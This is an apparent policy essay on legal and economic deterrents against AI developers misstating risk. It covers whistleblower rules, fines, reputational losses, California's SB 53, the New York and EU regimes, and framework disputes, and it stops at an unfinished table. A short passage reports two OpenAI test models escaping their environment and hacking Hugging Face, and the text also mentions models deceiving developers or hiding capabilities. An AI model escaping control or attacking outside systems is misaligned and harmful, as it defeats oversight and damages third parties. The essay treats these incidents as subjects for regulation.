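The Japanese drug maker Daiichi Sankyo was a careful buyer with expensive advisers, but when it bought control of Ranbaxy in 2008, it too missed what Thakur's small team had found by comparing Ranbaxy's own records. Arbitrators later ordered the former owners to pay Daiichi Sankyo about $500 million for concealing how serious the investigations were.

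### What staff at AI companies can report

Employees of frontier developers are well placed to report a lie about a safety test, but those who have signed away the right to talk, or believe they have, are of little use to a regulator.

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company released former employees from the terms. In a July complaint to the SEC, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's wider employment and non-disclosure agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any whistleblower reward. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures.

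The complaint relied on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can break the rule, and the SEC does not have to show that the agreement silenced anybody. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing staff waive whistleblower rewards. The rule therefore also applies to private AI developers.

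Rule 21F-17 protects only tips about possible securities violations. An OpenAI employee could use it to report that the company had lied to investors about a safety test, but not to report that an honestly described model was dangerous. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, the law behind the rule, protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. A researcher fired after telling only her manager would have to rely on another law, such as Sarbanes-Oxley, which covers internal reports of fraud but mainly at listed companies and their contractors.

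California went further in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and also requires large developers to publish information about their safety practices. It protects an employee who reports a reasonable belief that a frontier developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. The employee does not need to show that the developer broke any law, and can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to address the problem.

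Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. California offers no reward, and the earlier evidence on protection without payment is discouraging. After Sarbanes-Oxley strengthened job protection, the share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18% to 13%, according to Dyck and colleagues, although the later period included only five such cases.

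In May 2025, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate with support from both parties. The bill would forbid employers to retaliate against employees or contractors who report AI security weaknesses or "AI violations", a term that covers breaches of federal law and failures to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. No employment agreement could waive these protections. Grassley's office said in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage AI staff from approaching the government.

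*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the Senate Judiciary Committee, reports that twenty-two groups wrote in support of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it. As of June 2026, the last action listed on Legisletter's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, was the bill's referral to that committee in May 2025.

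### Dangers that break no law

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough, because it focuses on illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

SB 53 partly addresses that objection. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as help with making a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Suppose a safety researcher in California believes a new model will help criminals shut down hospital computers, and expects about 20 deaths. If no law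 forbids the release and the company has not lied about the model, SB 53 does not protect her warning.

The law also covers only employees whose job is to assess or deal with critical safety risks. It excludes an outside contractor hired to attack the model, and a product engineer who sees the same test results as the researcher. It does not cover warnings to journalists either, although the media exposed many of the largest frauds in the 1996 to 2004 sample.

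Trade-secret law adds to the risk. A federal statute gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to the government, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who gives an agency internal test results about a lawful but dangerous model can't rely on that immunity. In most American states the company could also fire her, because employers there can generally dismiss staff for any reason the law doesn't forbid.

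## Do the penalties deter?

Whistleblower rewards make a company more likely to get caught, but its decision to cheat also depends on how much it would lose if caught.

In the standard model of this choice, which the economist Gary Becker set out in the 1960s, someone who cares only about money cheats if the gain is larger than the chance of punishment multiplied by the penalty. Suppose the home-battery company can make an extra $100 million by hiding a fault, and the authorities catch and punish one in three such companies, roughly the detection rate that Dyck and colleagues estimated for accounting fraud. A $100 million fine would cost the company only $33 million on average, so hiding the fault would still be profitable. The fine would have to exceed $300 million ($100 million ÷ ⅓) to make honesty more profitable.

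Delay raises the figure. If the company pays the fine five years after the gain and earns 10% a year on the money in the meantime, the fine has to exceed about $483 million. A six-year gap between the offence and the settlement, common in the emissions cases, weakens a fine considerably.

### Why the model strains for companies

The fine needed to deter a company may be more than it can pay. If a battery company worth $10 billion would gain $4 billion by hiding a fault, and has a one-in-three chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $12 billion. But the company can lose at most $10 billion, which at those odds is an average loss of $3.3 billion. If half of such companies were caught, the average loss would rise to $5 billion, more than the gain. Spending more on detection can therefore deter companies in this position, while raising the maximum fine would not.

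The model also treats the company as one person. In practice, managers decide whether to cheat, and shareholders pay the fine. Suppose the chief executive owns 0.1% of the shares and will earn a $5 million bonus if sales hold up. A $300 million fine, enough to deter the company, would cost her $300,000 through her shares. If the chance of being fined is one in three, her expected loss is $100,000, a small fraction of the bonus.

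Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, note two reasons economists have given for fining companies. Shareholders and directors may be able to supervise managers more cheaply than the government can, and the threat of a fine may persuade a company to cooperate with investigators. Both arguments are weak if the chief executive controls the board.

### What companies lose besides the fine

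Fines are only part of what misreporting costs a company. Karpoff and colleagues examined 585 companies that the SEC or the Justice Department pursued for financial misreporting between 1978 and 2002. Regulators fined only 47 of them. Legal penalties, including shareholder settlements, averaged $23.5 million per company, but the 384 companies with enough data lost an average of 38% of their market value on the days when news of the misconduct came out.

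Some of the fall in share value would have happened without any punishment. If a company claims $10 million of assets that do not exist, and investors value its assets at one and a half times their book value, its shares carry $15 million of false value, which disappears once investors learn the truth. The researchers estimated this correction for each company and subtracted it from the fall, along with the fines and settlements. They called the rest the loss of reputation, meaning that investors, customers and suppliers would now deal with the company on worse terms.

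By this method, the correction of the inflated value accounted for about 25% of the total loss, legal penalties for 9%, and lost reputation for 67%. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08, of which only $0.36 was legal penalties.

These figures allow a rough test of Becker's model. Suppose a company inflates its value by $1 and has a one-in-three chance of exposure. If exposed, it loses that dollar and a further $3.08; otherwise, it keeps the dollar. On average, it ends up $0.36 worse off than if it had told the truth. If it faced only the legal penalties, it would end up about $0.55 better off. Legal penalties alone would deter such a company only if the chance of exposure rose to about three in four.

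The margin is thin, though. If fewer than about one in four companies were exposed, lying would pay on average, even after the loss of reputation. The calculation also exaggerates the gain by assuming that companies that escape exposure keep the false value for good. A manager who sells her shares before the truth comes out can profit even when the company does not.

The reputation figure is what is left after subtracting the losses the researchers could measure separately, so it includes everything else. News of false accounts may also lead investors to suspect the business is weaker than they thought. But several of the researchers' choices pushed the estimate down. For instance, they counted ordinary write-offs as corrections of false accounts, and they could not observe further losses at companies whose shares had stopped trading.

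A bigger limitation is that all 585 companies had misreported. Their losses show how heavily the market punishes a company that gets caught, but the sample excludes companies that stayed honest for fear of those losses. Direct evidence of deterrence is scarcer. Shimshack and Ward (2005), who compared fines for pollution with how plants behaved afterwards, remarked on a "surprising lack" of research into whether fines improve compliance.

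### When the victims are outsiders

Investors punish pollution much less severely. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, and share prices fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation. In one calculation, lost reputation made up about a fifth of the fall, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish that fifth from zero.

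Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with newer cases and again found no significant loss of reputation. Average penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the companies' value, so the main deterrent to pollution had weakened for the typical company.

Fraud and pollution differ in many ways, and American cases often become public in pieces over several years, which makes share prices hard to interpret. British cases from 2001 to 2011 allow a cleaner comparison. Britain's financial regulators normally said nothing until they had finished a case, then announced the misconduct and the penalty together. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, started with 341 announcements and kept 40 in which a listed company was involved, no news had leaked and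 nothing else was likely to have moved the share price.

| | Harm to customers or investors | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 26 | 14 |
| Change in share price over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Average fine, as a share of the company's value | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Average compensation, as a share of the company's value | 0.18% | None |
| Loss beyond fines and compensation | 2.31% | None |

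The first group included companies that sold customers unsuitable mortgage investments, and the second included banks that broke anti-money-laundering rules. Across all 40 cases, reputational losses were about nine times the fines, or about five times the fines and compensation combined. The small rise for the second group could easily be due to chance.

Forty cases is a small sample, and the result depends somewhat on which cases are in it. When Armour and colleagues put back most of the cases they had excluded, bringing the total to 80, the average fall for harm to customers or investors shrank to 1.32% and was no longer significant on one of their two statistical tests. But the gap between the two groups remained, and it fits the American results.

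The likely explanation is self-interest. A customer who learns that a bank cheated its customers has a reason to leave, and an investor who learns that a company invented its profits will demand a higher return. People harmed by a factory's pollution usually don't do business with it, so they have no business to withdraw.

Wehrly explains in *CEJS Fellowship Summary* that, in theory, the average total penalty, including lost reputation, should equal the harm done to society, so fines matter more where firms lose little reputation. Suppose the battery company's hidden fault does $400 million of damage and the company has a one-in-three chance of being punished. The total penalty when it is punished then has to be $1.2 billion. Lost sales may make up a large part of that if the victims are the company's own customers, but legal penalties have to make up nearly all of it if the fires burn down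 the neighbours' houses.

The British fines fell far short of this. They were only slightly larger for harm to outsiders, and the researchers concluded in a column for VoxEU, an economics website, that penalties for such harm should be much greater. Most victims of an AI-assisted biological attack would also be outsiders who had never dealt with the developer, but the maximum fines in the new state AI laws are tiny compared with the largest developers' revenue.

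A lie to a regulator can harm a firm's customers, outsiders, or both. Volkswagen's buyers had paid for clean cars, so they had reason to be angry, but most of the people who breathed the exhaust were not its customers. The market is least likely to punish lies about dangers that affect only people who don't deal with the firm.

### Punishing managers

Prison avoids both of the problems that fines have. The manager who lied serves the sentence herself, and it doesn't matter how much money she or the company has. American enforcers do pursue individuals in accounting cases. In the sample of 585 companies, Karpoff and colleagues counted criminal proceedings against 558 individuals but only 41 companies.

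Prosecutors have a less consistent record against individuals in cases about technology and safety. They charged nobody at GM or Ranbaxy, could not bring Takata's executives to trial, and lost their case against Boeing's Mark Forkner. Two Gree executives went to prison, but they were the first individuals convicted of failing to report under the consumer-safety law.

If one lie in three comes to light, and one exposed lie in ten sends a manager to prison, a manager who lies has a one in 30 chance of prison. In Becker's model, doubling the sentence would deter lying as much as doubling that chance. Criminologists generally find that people respond more to the chance of punishment than to its length, although most of their evidence comes from ordinary crime. If the same is true of managers, more convictions would deter them better than longer sentences.

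It is also uncertain whether directors' reputations suffer when investors sue their company for fraud. Karpoff and colleagues cite two studies that found little sign that they do, and a third that found outside directors lose seats on other companies' boards.

Congress tried to raise the odds of conviction with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which makes the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company personally certify its financial reports. An executive who signs a report she knows is false commits a crime. Signing makes it harder for her to blame subordinates and gives her a reason to ask questions first. But prosecutors still have to prove that she knew the report was false. A jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under this rule, even though several of his former finance chiefs had admitted taking part in the fraud.

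The misreporting study can't show whether certification deters, because none of its completed cases used the act's new powers. Karpoff and colleagues argue that their results support critics of the act's tougher penalties, since the market was already punishing misreporting severely. They also say they can't determine how large legal penalties should be without knowing how many companies escape detection. Their argument applies only to lies that hurt investors. When a lie endangers people outside the company, the market imposes almost no penalty, so a safety certificate would add a personal risk for whoever signs it.

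### Monitors and second chances

A deferred prosecution agreement is meant to reform a company without destroying it. A conviction can put thousands of employees out of work when only a few people did anything wrong. Under an agreement, the threat of reviving the charge gives the company a reason to behave. That threat is weak if companies think prosecutors will not carry it out, and prosecutors did not carry it out against Boeing.

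Unlike a fine, a monitor deters by raising the chance that someone notices the next offence. Monitors are most valuable where the evidence is inside the company and outsiders cannot easily measure the product.

It is hard to tell whether monitors prevent repeat offences. Prosecutors tend to choose them for companies with the worst controls, which might reoffend more often than others even if every monitor helped. Boeing's breach does not answer the question, because nobody knows what the company would have done with a monitor. Cummins's second emissions settlement suggests that an early, modest penalty does not reliably keep a company honest for decades.

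The Justice Department now uses monitors less. On 10 March 2026 it announced its first department-wide policy on corporate crime. Under the policy, prosecutors will not require a monitor for a company that reports its own misconduct and cooperates fully, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026).

### Hiding and confessing

Harsher penalties can lead companies to hide more. Suppose the battery company has already concealed its fault and faces a one-in-three chance of a $300 million fine. For $60 million, it could move records abroad and pay off witnesses, which would halve its chance of getting caught. That would save it $50 million in fines on average, less than the measures cost. If the fine is $600 million, the same measures save $100 million and become worthwhile. The company is still worse off than it would be under the smaller fine,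 so the larger one may deter other companies from concealing faults. But investigators will find it harder to catch this company, and customers may keep the dangerous battery for longer.

In the 1990s, the American law professor Jennifer Arlen pointed out that a company looking for wrongdoing by its own staff may find evidence that prosecutors then use against it. If the fine is the same whether or not the company looked, it may prefer not to look.

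The usual answer is leniency for companies that confess. If the battery company stays silent, it loses $100 million on average (one-third of $300 million), so it will confess only if confessing costs less. A $95 million fine for companies that report themselves would be enough, and it would hardly weaken deterrence, because a company that cheats would still expect to pay about $95 million. Letting companies that confess off completely gives them a stronger reason to do so, but it makes cheating safer for a company that plans to confess if investigators get close.

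Under Justice Department policy, a company that voluntarily reports misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem promptly will face no charges, no fine and no monitor unless there are aggravating circumstances, according to Davis Polk's *DOJ announces self-disclosure policy for all criminal cases*. These include widespread or especially serious misconduct and repeat offending, but prosecutors may decide not to charge even then. Covington's *DOJ Issues Department-Wide Criminal Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) notes that the policy covers all of the department's criminal enforcement except antitrust.

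The policy largely extends one that the department's Criminal Division adopted in May 2025. It is slightly tougher on companies that report but narrowly fail to qualify, which now get a smaller discount on their fines, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*. Some reports made first to another agency can also earn credit, which could help a manufacturer that tells a safety regulator about a defect before it knows whether anyone committed a crime.

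Prosecutors can waive only the penalties they control. In the misreporting study, share prices fell by about 25% on the day the first bad news came out, and they fell just as far when the company had disclosed the problem itself. A company that lied to investors would therefore still face most of its losses after confessing, so the promise of leniency may not persuade it. For a polluter, legal penalties are nearly all of its losses, so leniency gives it a much stronger reason to confess but also removes much more of the deterrent.

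Leniency towards companies is easier to defend if they help convict the people responsible. McDermott's *DOJ further incentivizes corporate self-disclosures in first uniform policy* reports that the Justice Department's new policy reaffirms its emphasis on holding individuals accountable. A company that confesses can give prosecutors the emails and witnesses they need to prove what a manager knew. If prosecutors still don't charge the manager, she keeps her bonus and the company pays no fine.

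## Which laws already require AI developers to be truthful about risk?

Securities law often does not cover developers' claims about danger, because they make many of those claims to the public or to governments rather than to investors. California was the first American state to regulate those claims directly. Its *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which also protects whistleblowers, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that explains which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Developers must follow the framework and tell the truth about it.

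### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only if the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with few customers could train one of the world's most powerful models and avoid most of these duties. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

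| What a large developer must produce | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | Yearly review; 30 days to publish a material change |
| Transparency report on a new model | The public | By the day of release |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
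| Report of a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | 15 days after discovery |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 requires the framework to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside testers and protects unreleased models from theft. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer could promise very little and still comply, but breaking a promise it has made is a violation.

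The transparency report must summarise the developer's risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part. Developers may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe the type of information removed. They must also keep the full text for five years, which could help investigators later.

### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Catastrophic risk covers only single incidents with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so the ban would not cover a lie about a chatbot's effect on teenagers' mental health.

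Unlike a shareholder suing for fraud, the attorney general does not have to prove that anyone relied on the statement, that anyone lost money, or that the developer misled people knowingly or recklessly. The ban exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement can still break the law.

Suppose a chief executive tells an interviewer that outside experts found no serious biological danger in a new model. If she knows that they tested only an older version, she is not speaking in good faith. If she believes the claim but never read the experts' report, her statement may not count as reasonable. The exception should protect her company if she read the report carefully and the experts made a mistake she could not have spotted.

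Legislators added this exception late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists it among amendments meant to answer the bill's opponents. Other amendments dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The exception is easier to defend than the smaller penalty. Without the exception, a developer could be liable for publishing an honest risk estimate that turned out to be wrong, and its lawyers would advise it to publish as little as possible.

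The $1 million ceiling applies to each violation, but SB 53 does not explain how to count violations. If a developer repeats one false sentence in ten documents, a court might find one violation or ten. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of a year's sales. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed a first-offence penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the ceiling would have been at least about $10 million.

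Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty under SB 53, and only large developers have to pay it. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk violates the act but owes no fine under it. Customers and competitors can complain to the attorney general about a lie, but they cannot sue under the act themselves, whereas shareholders can sue under Rule 10b-5.

### An attack that nobody had to report

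In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. California's SB 53 had not required the disclosure, according to Politico reporting relayed by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only if the risk meets the high thresholds described above. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it does not count.

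Earlier drafts covered more incidents, but an amendment on the committee's list limited certain categories to incidents that actually cause harm. American vehicle regulators, by contrast, require carmakers to report some crashes involving driving software even when nobody is hurt. Regulators can use minor incidents to see where a serious one is likely.

A month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin reports that the company had opposed the law before it passed. But OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident, covering conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. A model that escaped onto the internet without threatening anyone's data might not qualify.

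SB 53 also makes corrections optional. A developer that learns more after filing an incident report "may" amend it, whereas makers of household products must correct their reports. A developer that knowingly left a serious error in place might still violate the ban on misleading statements, but the attorney general would first have to find out about the error.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026. The front page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53.

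### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Lawmakers rewrote it to follow California's law closely, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. False statements count as violations, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

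Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, whereas California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53. The Gujarat experiment suggests that these audits will be more useful if developers neither choose nor pay their own auditors.

CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Newsom has since signed one law creating a framework for independent audits of AI systems and another creating a state register of AI auditors. SB 53 still requires large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors.

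The European Union's AI Act gives regulators much stronger powers to check what a developer tells them. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from the developer. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that information is not enough to judge whether the developer complies or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can require access to the model through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can also require a developer to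 restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules. The listed offences include supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request, and refusing access for an evaluation. For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

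The word "incomplete" covers half-truths. If the Commission asks for all tests of a model's hacking ability and the developer sends only the reassuring ones, the answer may be unlawful even if each document is accurate. But this offence depends on the Commission asking the right question. It would not cover an executive's misleading remark in an interview, because the remark would not be a response to a Commission request, though California's law could cover it.

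### Lying to Washington

The federal government has no equivalent of SB 53, but the general false-statements law, section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, applies to AI developers as it does to anyone else. It covers voluntary statements as well as compulsory ones. Some developers let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models under voluntary agreements, and a developer that knowingly gave the center falsified results could be prosecuted.

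| Law | Falsehoods it covers | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | California attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | False statements by large developers | New York attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
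| Section 1001 | Knowing lies and concealment in federal matters | Department of Justice | Usually five years in prison; for a company, $500,000 or twice the gain or loss |

Section 1001 is broad but hard to use, because prosecutors must prove that someone knew the statement was false. Courts have also generally required a legal duty to disclose before they punish a person for concealing a fact from the government. Few federal rules require AI developers to disclose information, so a developer that stays silent is unlikely to break this law. The law also does not cover a misleading blog post addressed only to the public.

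In September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and a company would not break the law just by ignoring it. But a company that told a federal official that its auditors had approved controls they had never seen could violate section 1001.

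### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk under the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the framework requires special safeguards for such models, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

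OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The company said the framework requires the extra safeguards only if a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. It accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said he did not find the wording ambiguous.

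A court would first have to decide what the framework required when OpenAI released the model. OpenAI's good faith might not settle the question, because SB 53's good-faith exception applies to misleading statements and not to the penalty for failing to follow a framework. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and they could treat a safety framework the same way. But they are also reluctant to penalise anyone for breaking an unclear rule, and SB 53 doesn't specify which approach to take.

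If OpenAI's reading is right, the case depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive test for this. It relied on tests of related abilities and on the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led global rankings for completing tasks independently. That is a good reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, but a model can lead a ranking without crossing the threshold in OpenAI's framework.

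OpenAI also told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. Even if a court found that OpenAI had breached the framework, this statement would probably be lawful as long as the company's reading was sincere and reasonable. The attorney general's office declined to say whether it was investigating.

The company may therefore benefit from its own unclear sentence. If the framework had said "any model at the high cybersecurity level must have these safeguards before release", the attorney general would only have needed to check the model's level and its safeguards. SB 53 gives developers little reason to write this precisely, because a vague promise satisfies the duty to publish and is harder to break.

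### Changing the promise

A developer can also replace a promise that has become inconvenient. If it materially changes its framework, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the law does not set a standard for the justification or expressly require the developer to publish the new terms before acting on them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how much a company can lawfully change its own safety commitments. The policy sets out the safeguards Anthropic intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new version, Anthropic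 would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic changed its scaling policy openly, so nobody who read the new version was deceived. The company had also described the policy as voluntary and published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its duties under SB 53. A prosecutor would have a case only if Anthropic had broken a binding promise while it was in force, or had misled people about what it was promising. For example, a company could commit fraud if it used a pledge to raise money after deciding to drop it but before announcing that decision.

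Under SB 53, developers set the limits in their own frameworks and can revise them. Revisions are sometimes justified, because tests that seemed useful a year ago may no longer measure anything, and a company that could never withdraw a promise would make fewer of them. But a developer has the most reason to withdraw a promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Volkswagen, by contrast, could not respond to a failed road test by raising the legal limit on nitrogen oxides, because the regulator set that limit.

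### Does the First Amendment protect silence about risk?

Companies can object that forcing them to publish opinions about danger violates the First Amendment, which also protects the right not to speak. Their best precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies express views on controversial subjects. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce that part of the law.

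The law at issue in another 2024 Ninth Circuit decision, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, may be closer to SB 53. It required online businesses to assess and report the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material. The court blocked that requirement, partly because companies had to give opinions about what might harm children. A developer could argue that assessments of catastrophic risk are equally contested opinions, and that a model that explains how to make a weapon is also producing text.

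California can reply that SB 53 concerns physical danger, not the merits of anyone's speech. Courts give governments more freedom to require factual, uncontroversial information about a product, such as a list of ingredients. A summary of a developer's tests and their results fits that description fairly well, but a forecast of how likely a model is to escape control fits it less well because experts disagree about such forecasts.

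SB 53's ban on misleading statements is easier to defend than its duty to publish, because the First Amendment does not protect fraud or misleading advertising. It protects a researcher's essay about the future of AI more strongly than a claim made to sell a product, so a court might apply the ban more narrowly than its wording suggests. As of November 2026, SB 53 was still in force, and no appeals court had decided how these precedents apply to it.

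### Could Congress override the states?

Federal law pre-empts, or overrides, state law where the two conflict or where Congress has chosen to exclude the states. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Supporters of pre-emption argue that developers sell the same model everywhere and should not face fifty sets of rules. They also argue that the risks are national, so one large state should not set policy for the whole country.

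That argument would be stronger if the main state laws conflicted. O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) found California's and New York's approaches similar even before New York revised its bill. SB 53 also lets California's emergency office accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's, if the federal rule is at least as strict. Pre-empting the state laws before Congress writes any such rules would free developers from those laws' obligations without giving the public a replacement.

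The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in July 2025, as O'Melveny notes. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. When Newsom signed the audit laws in September 2026, he was still urging the federal government to adopt national rules.

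Even a broad federal law overriding state AI rules might allow lawsuits over deception. In *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), smokers accused a tobacco company of deceiving them by marketing cigarettes as "light". Federal law barred states from imposing their own smoking-and-health rules on cigarette advertising, but the Supreme Court let the smokers' claim proceed because it rested on a general duty not to deceive. If Congress overrode SB 53 with similar wording, developers might no longer have to publish frameworks in California, but the state could still use its ordinary consumer-protection law against those that lied about their models.

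## What have enforcers alleged against AI developers so far?

Enforcers have relied mainly on ordinary consumer-protection law against AI developers. The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive" practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. Unlike a shareholder suing for fraud, the agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead or that anyone lost money.

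The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If the home-battery company advertises that its battery cannot catch fire, the FTC can win by showing that the company never tested the claim, even if no battery has ever burned. This helps with technologies that are hard to assess, because the agency can ask what evidence the company had without having to prove how dangerous the product is.

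A practice can also be unfair even if nobody has said anything false. The FTC must then show that the practice is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim under Section 5. It can order the company to stop, and then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of the order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the agency's main way of recovering customers' money in court. The states have similar laws, and many allow fines for a first offence.

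### The FTC and AI

The FTC's earlier AI cases involved small companies that exaggerated what their products could do.

| Company | What it claimed | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
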